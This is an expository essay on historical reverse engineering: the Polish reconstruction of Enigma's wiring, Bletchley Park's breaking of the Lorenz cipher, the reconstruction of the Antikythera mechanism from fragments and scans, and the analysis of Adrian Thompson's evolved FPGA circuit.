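H was a single cycle of all 26 letters, beginning a, y, u, r, i, c. Writing the alphabet underneath it gives the rotor's wiring, with a going to a, y to b, u to c, and so on. The alphabet could start at any of 26 places, so 26 wirings fit. They differ only in how far one face of the rotor is turned relative to the other, and all of them satisfy the equations because a matching turn in Q cancels the difference. The weights of the cheese-festival neuron had a similar freedom. The Poles apparently found the right wiring by trial and error. The French material included German training examples with the plain text, the cipher text and the key, and only correctly oriented rotors would turn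 one text into the other.

This gave them one rotor out of three. But the Germans regularly changed the order of the rotors to make the cipher harder to break, which eventually put each rotor in the right-hand position, where Rejewski's method applied. The French key lists covered two months with such a change in between, so he recovered a second rotor in the same way. He could then deduce the third rotor and the reflector.

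### The guess about the entry drum

The equations above leave out the entry drum, as Rejewski's 1980 paper does for simplicity. The drum is a fixed part with 26 contacts between the plugboard and the right-hand rotor. The wires from the plugboard could reach those contacts in any order, which adds another unknown permutation, J, next to S in every equation.

The commercial Enigma's keys were wired to its entry drum in keyboard order (Q, W, E, R, T, Z and so on). Rejewski wrongly assumed that the military machine was the same. F.L.C. quotes him recalling that the mistake wasted so much time that "we nearly broke off the studies of Enigma". An error in this order spoils all the later calculations without showing where the problem is.

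He solved this problem by guessing. If the engineers had not used the order of the keyboard, he reasoned, perhaps they had used alphabetical order. They had connected A to A, B to B and so on, so he could drop J from the equations.

There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, too many to try blindly. The guess was easy only for someone thinking about what an engineer might do, and even then not everyone made it. The British codebreaker Dilly Knox had got stuck on the same connection and was shocked when the Poles told him the answer in 1939. Rejewski's prior knowledge of the commercial machine gave him the general design, but also a wrong detail that almost ended the project.

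### Knowing the machine and knowing the day's key

Rejewski treats recovering the machine and recovering the daily keys as opposite problems. He first used keys for a certain period, supplied by the French, to work out the wiring. He then had to use the wiring to find the keys for each new day. The rotor order, rotor positions and plugboard settings all changed, and even a perfect replica of the machine could not decrypt messages without them.

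The plugboard does not affect the lengths of the cycles in AD, BE and CF, so these lengths depend only on the rotors. To measure them, the Poles built the cyclometer, which contained two sets of rotors. The right-hand rotor of the second set was three places further on, matching the distance between the first and fourth letters of a message. When the operator switched on the current at one letter, it ran back and forth through both sets and lit the bulbs for a whole pair of cycles. Counting the bulbs gave the lengths, which the Poles catalogued for all 105,456 rotor settings. They could then collect a day's openings, write down the cycle lengths and look up the rotor order and the plugboard, though other details of the key needed a separate method.

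The catalogue worked until 15 September 1938, when most German units stopped using a common basic position. Each operator now chose his own for every message, so the codebreakers no longer had 80 openings enciphered in the same way. But operators still typed the message key twice. Henryk Zygalski, another Polish codebreaker, designed perforated sheets that used the occasional message in which a letter of the key was enciphered as the same letter both times. Each hole marked a rotor position at which this could happen, and when the codebreakers stacked enough sheets for a day's messages, light came through a single hole.

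The Germans also changed the machine itself, replacing the reflector in November 1937 and increasing the stock of rotors from three to five in December 1938. At a meeting in Warsaw on 25 July 1939, the Poles gave their methods and equipment, along with copies of the reconstructed machine, to the French and the British.

Codebreakers treated the wiring of a rotor as an arbitrary permutation, and whether it really was one remained an open question for some ninety years after the reconstruction. In 2021, cryptography researchers tested this on more than sixty historical Enigma rotors. They fed one letter into a rotor at each of its 26 positions and counted how many different letters came out. The average is about 16 for a randomly wired rotor. For the historical rotors it was 22.2, far too high for chance. Rotor III of the German military machine has a pattern visible to the naked eye, with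 contacts A to F leading to B, D, F, H, J and L.

The designers evidently chose the wirings by a rule, probably to make the output letters as varied as possible, but their criteria are unknown. Rejewski recovered the wiring without learning why they had chosen it. He did not need the reason to decipher messages, and his equations would have worked just as well for rotors wired at random.

### Two Lorenz messages with one key

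Bletchley Park called the Lorenz machine Tunny. It enciphered teleprinter messages, which represent each of 32 characters by five signs, each a dot or a cross. The machine generated a long stream of key characters and combined each message character with a key character by adding them sign by sign. Two equal signs gave a dot and two different signs gave a cross, which is the XOR operation that logic gates perform in a chip. Adding the same key again restored the message.

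If an operator using this kind of cipher sends two messages with the same key, adding the two cipher texts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two plain texts. A codebreaker can then try a likely word at each position in the first message and see whether readable text appears in the second. Bletchley Park called such a pair a "depth". It was easy to spot because both messages began with the same twelve-letter indicator, which the codebreakers took to give the starting positions of twelve wheels.

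On 30 August 1941 two very long messages went from Vienna to Athens with the same indicator, HQIBPEXEZMUG. John Tiltman, who led the research section's attack on them, recalls in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution* that the shorter one had 3,976 characters and the other about 500 more. Both were attempts to type the same message, but they differed in spacing, typing errors and corrections. If the operator had typed it identically both times, adding the two ciphertexts would have produced only dots. Because of the differences, the two texts slowly got further out of step, and whatever Tiltman had read in the version that was ahead helped him predict the other.

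The work took him about ten days. Subtracting the plain text from the cipher text gave him the key, but for most of that time he had two candidate keys, because the sum of two texts doesn't show which text belongs to which transmission. He could tell which key was right only when he reached the end of the shorter message. He then had 3,976 consecutive characters of pure machine output.

### How Tutte found the first wheel

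According to Tiltman, the research section then made no progress for about four months. It had wrongly assumed that each of the machine's five streams of signs was a sum of regularly repeating patterns with short periods.

About three months after Tiltman recovered the key, the head of the section gave a copy to William Tutte, who had started at Bletchley Park in May 1941. Tutte describes what he did with it in his 1998 lecture *FISH and I*. He had been trained to write a text in rows of a fixed length and look for repeats from row to row. A wheel that returns to its starting point after a certain number of steps produces vertical repeats when the row length is that number or a multiple of it.

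Tutte took the lengths to try from the twelve-letter indicators. Eleven of the letters seemed to have 25 possible values, and the last had only 23. He multiplied the two numbers to get 575, which let him test both lengths at once. He had little faith in this but "thought it best to seem busy", so he wrote the first of the five streams in seven rows of 575 signs.

Vertical repeats were no more common than expected by chance. But Tutte noticed many repeats on a diagonal, each one place off from the row above, so he tried rows of 574, and the repeats lined up vertically. Since 574 is 14 × 41, he then tried rows of 41, which gave an even better result. One component of the first stream came from a wheel with 41 positions.

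The rest of the stream was not periodic, which is why earlier attempts had failed. The codebreakers could still separate the two components because about three quarters of the signs in the remainder were the same as the sign before. When the stream is written in rows of 41, the wheel contributes the same sign to a given column in each of the roughly 97 rows. The wheel therefore has the same sign at two neighbouring positions if their columns mostly agree, and different signs if they mostly disagree. Comparing neighbours around all 41 columns gives the pattern of the whole wheel, except that all its dots and crosses might be exchanged. That makes no difference, provided one also exchanges them in the remainder.

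Once the first wheel's effect was removed, the remainder looked like a pattern of 43 signs stretched irregularly, because a second wheel, with 43 positions, sometimes moved on and sometimes stood still. Tutte called the regular wheel chi and the irregular one psi.

### From one stream to twelve wheels

The whole research section then joined in, and Tutte thought it an exaggeration to credit him with the complete solution. The other four streams also each divided into a chi wheel and a psi wheel. The section still had to find out what made the psi wheels stop. *General Report on Tunny* (Good, Michie and Timms, 1945), an internal history classified until 2000, records the reasoning.

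The section used the stretched pattern of each psi wheel to work out some of the moments when that wheel must have moved or stood still. Ten of the indicator's twelve letters presumably set the five chi and five psi wheels. That left two letters to control the stopping, too few for five independent mechanisms. So the section supposed that all five psi wheels moved together, and it compared the five incomplete records of their movement. The records were compatible and combined into one nearly complete sequence. This was also a stretched pattern, produced by a wheel with 37 positions, and a wheel with 61 positions that moved regularly controlled the stretching.

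| Wheels | Positions | When they move |
|---|---|---|
| Five chi wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | At every character |
| Five psi wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All together, when the 37-position wheel shows a cross |
| First motor wheel | 61 | At every character |
| Second motor wheel | 37 | When the 61-position wheel shows a cross |

Rejewski began with a list of Enigma's parts, but the British had to work out the parts of Lorenz from its output. Each time they removed one wheel's effect from the output, they could see a regularity in the remainder that had been hidden before.

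The section could not tell from one stretch of key which features belonged to the machine and which to one day's settings. It tried to decipher other messages from around 30 August with the patterns it had found, but failed. It then solved two older pairs of messages, from 3 and 21 July. The *General Report on Tunny* explains that the section compared the three solutions and established that the wheel order was fixed, that the psi patterns could stay in use for more than a month and the chi patterns for many days, and that the motor wheel patterns changed more often.

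### How much depended on luck

Tutte found the period of 41 partly by accident. His reason for trying 575 had nothing to do with the first stream, and 574 happened to be a multiple of 41. But the clue from the indicator was sound, because the fifth chi wheel does have 23 positions. If he had gone on to the fifth stream, rows of 575 would have worked as intended, and he remarks that people would then have praised his pure analytic reasoning instead of his undeserved good luck.

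He thought two German mistakes mattered more. The Germans sent a very long pair of messages with the same key. They also chose psi patterns with too many runs of identical signs, which caused the sluggishness that revealed the wheels. He believed the machine would have stayed secret if they had made only one of these mistakes.

The events of the following spring support him. On 29 March 1942 the British intercepted three messages with the same key, which gave them about a thousand characters of unambiguous key. They could not analyse it, even though they knew how the machine worked. The Germans had changed the psi patterns so that a sign was as likely to differ from the one before as to match it, so comparing neighbouring columns no longer revealed anything. The section succeeded only with the help of two other messages, sent on 3 March with almost identical indicators. Only two chi wheels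 had different settings, so the difference between the two keys directly showed the periods of those wheels. The *General Report on Tunny* concludes that the machine would probably never have been broken without a stretch of key from before the change.

In July 1942 Alan Turing devised a method that could analyse an ordinary stretch of key despite the new patterns. The same month, the research section read current Tunny messages for the first time. Nobody at Bletchley Park had yet seen the machine. Immediately after Germany's surrender in 1945, an Allied team found two machines of a later model in Field Marshal Kesselring's communications train at Salzburg and brought one back.

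## How the Antikythera mechanism was reconstructed from fragments

The Antikythera mechanism is a bronze astronomical calculator that sank with a ship off the Greek island of Antikythera in about the 60s BC. Sponge divers brought it up in 1901, almost certainly in one piece. It lay unrecognised in the National Archaeological Museum in Athens until it split apart and exposed its gearwheels. Nobody has found a second example to check a reconstruction against, whereas the codebreakers who worked out the Lorenz machine could eventually compare their account with a captured machine.

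About a third of the device survives, in 82 fragments. Of the 30 remaining gears, 27 are in the largest piece, Fragment A, and Fragments B, C and D have one each. Even gathering the fragments took a century. Freeth, Jones and colleagues (2008) report in *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism* that Fragment E was found in the museum in 1976 and Fragment F in its stores in 2005.

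The mechanism was a wooden-framed box, about 33 by 18 by 10 centimetres, with dials on the front and back. The user turned an input on the side, probably by hand, and the gears moved all the pointers together. Each pointer's speed depends on the gears' tooth counts and which gears mesh, so investigators had to work out both.

### Seeing inside the lumps

The British physicist Derek de Solla Price began studying the fragments in the 1950s. According to *Decoding an Ancient Computer*, he first identified about a dozen gears and estimated their tooth counts. He improved the counts in a 1974 study, using the first X-rays of the mechanism. The Past's *The Antikythera Mechanism* says Charalambos and Emily Karakalos made and analysed these X-rays, which revealed all 30 gears.

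An ordinary X-ray image superimposes everything along the line of sight. In one part of Fragment A, five layers of gears fit into about seven millimetres, so their teeth overlap in the image. *Price's Metonic Gear Train* notes that Price and Charalambos Karakalos argued about some of the tooth counts. Price also misunderstood one of the connections between gears.

Michael Wright, then at the Science Museum in London, corrected that mistake with his collaborator Alan Bromley. In 1990 Wright had begun taking a different kind of X-ray, moving the source and the film together so that one layer stayed sharp while the others blurred. Ramsey (*X-ray Tomography of the Antikythera Mechanism*, 2012) recalls that Bromley took most of the data to Australia for several years, which delayed publication.

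In 2005 an Anglo-Greek team scanned the fragments with computed tomography. The scanner takes thousands of X-ray pictures of a fragment as it rotates, and software uses them to calculate how strongly each point inside absorbs X-rays, so investigators can look at a single thin slice. The fragments were too fragile to travel, so the company X-Tek drove an eight-tonne machine to Athens. It had calculated that solid bronze as thick as Fragment A would weaken even its new 450-kilovolt beam by a factor of 10³⁷, and was, in Ramsey's words, "hoping for a lot of corrosion". Hewlett-Packard also recorded the surfaces so that researchers could re-light them on a screen from any direction.

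Scanning the fragments took just over two weeks and produced 600 gigabytes of data. Reading the inscriptions took far longer. Each slice of the scan is flat but the inscribed plates are warped, so a letter that is legible in one slice can be missing from the next, 0.02 millimetres away.

The readings also depended on the software placing each X-ray picture at the right angle. In the sharpest scan of Fragment A, the computer had failed to record 25 pictures, so the software placed later ones at the wrong angles. *Improved X-ray computed tomography reconstruction of the largest fragment* (Pakzad, Iacoviello and colleagues, 2018) corrected the error. One eclipse hour that researchers had read first as 8 and then as 2 turned out to be 8. Researchers have transcribed about 3,000 of an estimated 15,000 characters.

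### Counting teeth that are gone

Hardly any of the gears are complete. To estimate how many teeth each one originally had, Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues, in *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism* (2006), measured the angle of every surviving tooth tip, as seen from the gear's centre. They then fitted gears with evenly spaced teeth to those angles and looked for the number of teeth that gave the smallest root-mean-square deviation between the real tips and the fitted ones.

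Suppose a third of a gear survives, with 18 teeth in a row. Neighbouring tips are 6.79 degrees apart on a gear with 53 teeth and 6.67 degrees apart on one with 54. Nobody could see that difference across a single gap in corroded metal, but over the 17 gaps between the surviving teeth it adds up to 2.1 degrees, almost a third of a tooth. A long arc can therefore show how many teeth the gear had, while a short one may leave several possibilities.

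The tooth count also depends on where the investigator places the gear's centre. If it is too far from the surviving teeth, all the gaps look too narrow and the count comes out too high. Where damage had obscured the centre, the team let the software vary its position as well, and accepted that more than one solution might fit.

The team used the same kind of analysis on the dials. It confirmed a total of 235 divisions on the upper back dial from 34 surviving marks, and established a total of 223 on the lower one from 48 marks.

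### From teeth to months

The mechanism's largest wheel turns once a year. Behind it is a smaller wheel with 64 teeth, and Wright (2025), in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, sets out the train that leads from there to the upper back dial. The 64-tooth wheel drives one with 38 teeth, which shares a shaft with a wheel of 53. That drives a wheel of 96, which shares a shaft with one of 15, and the 15 drives a final wheel of 53. Each pair multiplies the speed by the teeth of the driving wheel divided by the teeth of the driven wheel:

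64/38 × 53/96 × 15/53 = 5/19

The pointer turns five times in 19 years. Its dial is a spiral with five turns of 47 divisions each, so the pointer passes 235 divisions in that time. Nineteen years are within about two hours of 235 lunar months, a match known as the Metonic cycle after the Greek astronomer Meton, so each division represents one lunar month.

The last wheel in the train is lost, and researchers inferred its 53 teeth from what the dial had to do. Nobody could have worked out the other gears from the cycle alone, because many trains produce the ratio 5/19. Wright points out that a single pair of gears would be enough, for example with 25 and 95 teeth.

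The actual train brings in a factor of 53 and then cancels it, which seems pointless until one follows another branch. Freeth and colleagues proposed a lost 27-tooth wheel on a shaft that has visibly broken off. It would drive a large wheel with 223 teeth, for which earlier models had found no use:

64/38 × 53/96 × 27/223 = 477/4237

This wheel turns once in about 8.9 years. The same number follows from astronomy. In 19 years the Moon goes round the zodiac 254 times (235 months plus the Sun's own 19 circuits). Its speed also varies, with a slightly longer period, because its orbit is elliptical. The Saros, an eclipse cycle known to the Babylonians, equates 239 of those longer periods with 223 lunar months. The number of circuits per year minus the number of speed cycles per year is

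254/19 − (239/223 × 235/19) = 477/4237

This is the rate at which the most distant point of the Moon's orbit moves around the sky. Since 477 is 9 × 53, the designer needed a factor of 53 for this wheel and then had to cancel it for the dials.

The large wheel carries two gears whose axes are 1.1 millimetres apart. A pin on one moves in a slot in the other, so the second gear alternately speeds up and slows down, running up to about 6.5 degrees ahead of or behind the first. This reproduces the Moon's motion as described in a theory by the Greek astronomer Hipparchos. Wright had noticed the pin and slot earlier but rejected the idea that they represented the Moon.

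This is strong evidence for the reconstruction, since 53 teeth are awkward to cut and an odd choice without a reason. The reconstruction also explained parts that had no known purpose. The evidence is weaker for any gear whose remains allow several tooth counts. An investigator may use astronomy to choose among them, but the chosen count then can't independently support the astronomy.

### What the inscriptions settled

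An inscription on the back cover described the dials. Much of it survives only as mirror-image impressions in the deposits that formed against the cover. Freeth and colleagues read in it the phrase "spiral divided into 235 sections" and the number 223, which gave them direct evidence about the dials, independent of the gears.

The team also used the lower dial as a check. They found 16 groups of symbols in some of the dial's month divisions, marking possible eclipses with an initial for the Moon, the Sun or both. They compared the sequence with eclipses between 400 and 1 BC and found 121 starting dates that matched it exactly. They used those matches to predict where the missing symbols had been.

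Known cycles also helped to recover text. On the upper dial, Freeth and colleagues found traces of writing in 49 of the 235 divisions, sometimes only one letter. They knew how a 19-year calendar is organised, so they could work out which divisions should bear the same month name. By combining the traces from those divisions, they identified all twelve months.

The 2006 reconstruction still got one of the back dials wrong. The dial is small and divided into quarters, which seemed to represent the four 19-year cycles in a 76-year cycle. But the quarters also fit a four-year calendar, and the 2008 study identified the dial as a calendar of the Greek games, including the Olympics.

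Such corrections have left the main structure intact. *The Cosmos in the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth and Jones, 2012) reports general agreement on the functions of 29 of the 30 surviving gears, all except the one in Fragment D.

### The missing planets

Investigators have much less evidence for the front of the mechanism. They can infer part of the display from the gearing that drove the Sun and Moon pointers. Holes, flat areas and broken pillars on the main wheel suggest that it carried more machinery, but none of that machinery survives, except perhaps the gear in Fragment D. The strongest evidence for planets is again text. The back cover lists them in the usual Greek order of distance from the Earth, each with a "little sphere", and mentions the "Cosmos".

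In 2016 researchers published two numbers from the front cover, 462 in the section on Venus and 442 in the section on Saturn. They interpret these as periods in years. Venus goes through 289 cycles relative to the Sun in 462 years, and Saturn goes through 427 in 442 years. Both relations are very accurate and, unusually, suitable for gears. The Babylonians had an accurate relation for Venus, 720 cycles in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime and would require a wheel with that many teeth.

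Freeth, Higgon and colleagues at University College London (UCL) built a complete model of the front around these numbers in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (2021). They propose that the designer combined known periods until one had small enough factors. Doubling the 1,151-year relation and adding the old rule of 5 cycles in 8 years gives 1,445 cycles in 2,310 years, and dividing both numbers by five gives 289 cycles in 462 years.

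The group assigns the gear in Fragment D to Venus. It has 63 teeth, a reliable count since only three are missing, and it shares the factors 3 and 7 with 462. In the model it completes this train (apart from an extra wheel that does not affect the ratio):

51/44 × 34/63 = 289/462

Only the 63-tooth wheel survives. Other combinations of wheels, such as 51/66 × 51/63, would give the same ratio, so the group also uses the space available and features of the main wheel to choose among them. The group describes its Venus and Mercury trains as "*strongly* indicated by the evidence".

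The inscription gives no legible periods for Mercury, Mars and Jupiter. The group chose them by accuracy, by whether gears could produce them, and by economy, meaning that several planets could share a wheel. Economy is a plausible criterion because the surviving trains share gears. But Wright considers those trains "clumsy, uneconomical and mechanically objectionable". He shows that four pairs of gears could have done the work of six at the back, and suspects that someone altered the instrument in antiquity. If he is right, the most economical design is a less reliable guide to what the maker built.

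Freeth and colleagues acknowledge that no direct evidence survives for the gearing of Mars, Jupiter, Saturn or the Sun's varying speed. They also call two features of their model hypothetical: a double-ended hand for the points where the Moon crosses the Sun's path, and a system of letters linking the planets' rings to the inscriptions. They do not claim the model is a replica. Wright thinks it may be closer to the truth than his own model, but reserves judgement on features that nobody has tested in practice.

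### Several machines for one set of holes

In 2002, Wright used a working model to show that Greek gearing could have driven pointers for all five planets known at the time. His version had eight pointers on one axis. Freeth and Jones objected that it was needlessly complicated and fitted the fragments poorly. They proposed simpler gearing based on the pin-and-slot device that the mechanism uses for the Moon.

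The 2012 model and UCL's 2021 model interpret the four spokes of the main wheel differently. In the 2012 model, the spokes carry parts for Venus, Mercury and the Sun's varying speed, and a pierced lug on the fourth spoke has no explanation. In the 2021 model, the parts for the Sun's varying speed are on another plate. The spokes serve Venus, Mercury, the points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, and the Sun's average motion, which gives the lug a purpose.

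The UCL model also changed the display, putting the planets on concentric rings. Freeth and Jones had argued that this was impossible because the device for the Moon's phase needed the Sun's motion right next to the Moon's, which would put the Sun in the wrong place in the Greek order. Their argument ruled out only one way of building a ring display. The UCL model feeds the Sun's average motion to the phase device separately, so the visible Sun can take its proper place.

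Other proposals depart further. One gave each planet its own small dial, which Freeth and Jones reject because the inscription treats the Sun, Moon and planets as a single ordered series. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) questions whether the device showed planets at all and presents it as a calculator of solar and lunar time. It uses holes in the main wheel to position four lost gears for a reminder dial, meant to show the user when to move the calendar ring by a day. The inscriptions make it hard to argue that the device showed no planets. But where gears are lost, more than one mechanism can fit the surviving metal, and a similar problem arises in interpreting neural networks.

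### How many holes were under the calendar ring?

The reminder dial makes sense only if the calendar had 365 days. Fragment C preserves part of a ring marked with Egyptian month names, and the Egyptian year had 365 days. That calendar slipped by a day against the solar year every four years, so the user could shift the ring and pin it in place using a row of holes underneath. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues estimated that there were 363 to 365 holes.

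According to Popular Science's *The world's oldest mechanical computer used a lunar calendar*, Chris Budiselic, a YouTuber who wanted to build a replica, remeasured the holes with colleagues. In 2020 they argued for a lunar year of 354 days, or twelve months averaging 29½ days. But their 99% confidence interval, from 346.8 to 367.2, included 365.

In *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, Woan and Bayley (2024) reanalysed the measurements. They assumed that the maker had spaced the holes evenly around a circle, with random errors, and that the ring had later broken into sections that shifted and turned slightly. Their model allowed different errors along the circle and across it, since a craftsman can scribe a circle accurately and still space the holes badly. They found errors of 0.129 millimetres along the circle and 0.028 millimetres across it. Separating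 the two reduced the uncertainty in the count by about two thirds.

With 79 usable holes, the best estimate was 355.24, with a 68% interval of about 1.4 either way. When the researchers left out two very short sections and the holes next to breaks, it was 354.08. If the number was whole, the probabilities are:

| Holes in the full ring | All usable holes | Without doubtful holes |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 7.8% | 20.6% |
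| 354 | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| 355 | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| 356 | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| 357 | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| 360 | 0.08% | 0.01% |

With all the data, 354 holes is about 229 times as likely as 360, and 365 is not plausible. The holes do not single out 354, though, which is attractive largely because a lunar year has that many days. The calculation also assumes that the spacing stayed regular in the lost three quarters of the ring.

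Wright finds no fault with the 2020 team's analysis, but he cannot see why someone who knew the 19-year cycle would put a 354-day year on the main display. He notes that Fragment C doesn't join any other fragment and could conceivably belong to a different instrument, though he provisionally accepts that it belongs to this one. *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025) still assumes 365 holes and links the positions of the front dial's rings to 23 December 178 BC.

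### Would the gears have turned?

A reconstruction with the right gear ratios can still jam. The mechanism's teeth are triangular, unlike modern ones, and its maker cut them by hand. Mike Edmunds of Cardiff University had used the 2005 scans to measure irregularities in the teeth. In *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Szigety and Arenas (2025) included those errors in a computer simulation of the gears.

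The teeth's triangular shape had little effect by itself. With perfectly spaced teeth, the Moon pointer was typically off by 0.6 degrees. With Edmunds's errors added, 27 of 30 simulated runs jammed. On average, the Moon's gear train stopped after 129 days of simulated time, the 19-year calendar's after 234 days and the eclipse dial's after 121 days.

Szigety and Arenas conclude that either the mechanism never worked or, more likely, its original errors were smaller than those Edmunds found. Two thousand years of seawater may have deformed the gears, the scans may not locate worn tips precisely, and many gears are incomplete. The simulation also depends on the assumptions that the gap between meshing gears is favourable, that one kind of error is divided equally between badly spaced teeth and off-centre axles, and that every gear is perfectly flat and round.

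In the simulation, with the largest errors that still let the gears turn, the Moon pointer was typically off by 9.5 degrees. The pin and slot shift the pointer by only about 6.5 degrees, so a user of such a machine might never have noticed their effect.

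## An electronic circuit that had no designer

Investigators of chips, cipher machines and the Antikythera mechanism could all ask what a sensible designer would have done. Rejewski guessed the wiring of Enigma's entry drum this way. The question was no help with a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, because an automatic search had arranged its components. Thompson had set the task and owned the chip, but he still had to reverse engineer the result.

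In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson reports using a field-programmable gate array, a type of reconfigurable chip. The chip had a 64 by 64 grid of cells, of which he used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell computes a simple function of signals from its four neighbours and can also pass signals straight through. Eighteen bits configure a cell, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a complete circuit. No string could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

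The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while the two waves repeat every thousandth and every ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

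He also dropped the rules of digital design. A logic gate is an amplifier whose output settles at fully high or fully low if it has enough time. Designers provide that time by letting signals loop back only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock. Without this restriction, the cells could also operate between high and low, where the usual description of a chip as logic gates is no longer accurate.

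### Mutation, selection and the fitness test

The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each onto the chip, tested it and gave it a fitness score. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the best string having on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. Usually it joined the start of one parent to the end of another. It then flipped bits at random, on average 2.7 per string. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but selection keeps the occasional improvement, and later mutations can build on it.

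In each test the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness was proportional to

|k₁ Σ₁ i − k₂ Σ₁₀ i|,

where i is the total for one burst, Σ₁ sums over the 1 kHz bursts and Σ₁₀ over the 10 kHz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero, since otherwise small measurement effects rewarded such circuits and the search got stuck on them. An earlier test, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed altogether.

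| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct |

The outputs for the two tones swapped during the search, but this didn't lower the score because the formula takes the absolute value. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks. Nearly all of that time was spent on the five-second tests, and he worked on another project in the meantime.

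### Disabling cells one by one

To find the working parts, Thompson first traced every path that could reach the output, which eliminated about half the cells and wires. Then he used ablation. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and repeated the fitness test. If performance dropped, the program restored the cell; otherwise it left the cell disabled. It repeated this process until it could disable no more cells.

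Some cells in the top left corner individually had effects too small for the test to detect, but disabling them all together did noticeable harm. Thompson therefore watched an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change there, looking for rare spikes. If he had tested these cells only one at a time, he would have dismissed them all as irrelevant.

The search left 32 cells. A few of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. Disabling one of these, in the top left corner, caused occasional false pulses or a slight delay. Disabling another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, although its computed output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced the circuit through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours, and even a perfect netlist would have omitted such an influence.

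The circuit also depended on temperature, though less than its reputation suggests. In Thompson's measurements, it worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. Outside that range, the frequencies it separated shifted. He warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. In each case, the output for one of the tones flickered for a small fraction of the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, nevertheless describes the circuit as working only in the lab's specific temperature conditions.

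Moving the configuration to a different part of the same chip reduced its fitness by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and a hundred more generations of search restored perfect performance.

### An inactive circuit that measured time

In 1999 Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell published a much closer analysis. The work was difficult because test equipment can reach only a small region of such a chip, as Layzell had described in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998).

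They first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and redrew the configuration as a logic diagram, which had three parts, A, B and C, and several feedback loops. They knew the diagram could not fully describe the circuit, because the loops broke the rules that make such diagrams valid, but they could still use it to predict what would happen when the circuit's input was high. Many of the gates were of types such as AND and OR, in which one input can make the other irrelevant. Whenever the input was high, a cascade of these gates would interrupt every loop in A and B, and both parts would freeze within 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Part C, which contains the output, is a loop that would most likely hold a constant value.

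Next they examined the output, which changed only when the input dropped from high to low. The circuit responded correctly even to a single isolated pulse. The high half of each cycle lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz, so the circuit was distinguishing long pulses from short ones. It did so within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, yet according to the logic diagram it had been inactive during the pulse.

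Thompson and Layzell checked this in several ways. Power consumption, which rises when signals in a chip change, fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to the chip's pins, one at a time. This sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour they wanted to observe, but they watched at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity. Signals too brief to observe at a pin might still have been circulating, so they configured two cells as a detector for very short pulses, which also found nothing.

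They also tried to reproduce the behaviour outside the original chip. A computer simulation never distinguished the pulses, however much they varied the delays and stray capacitances. They then built the circuit from separate small chips that imitated how the original implements its gates, which also failed. The failures suggested that the circuit relied on some property of the original chip that neither copy included. The simulation did confirm that the logic freezes within tens of nanoseconds.

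### Evidence from an ancestor

Thompson and Layzell then went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and oscillated afterwards, at one of two frequencies depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell's function did not use.

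This comparison showed that the ability to measure time had arisen from a change that the logic diagram could not represent. It was also further evidence against hidden pulses, because the mutation had not changed the feedback loops. Copies of a neural network saved during training offer similar evidence.

The investigators also looked in the final circuit for oscillations like the ancestor's, and found them inside part A. When the pulse ends, A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depend on how long the pulse lasted. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output, which C's loop holds while the rest of the circuit continues to oscillate. Thompson and Layzell understood B and C well enough to reproduce their behavior in simulation.

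This also explained the grey cells. They all lay on or next to the paths that carried signals from A to B and C, where tiny delays mattered. Changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

They could explain how two of the three parts produced a steady output, but they never identified the physical effect central to the timing, which made A's starting state depend on the length of the pulse. They ruled out several explanations, including activity in the circuit and heating of the chip by its own current. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged, but could not confirm it.

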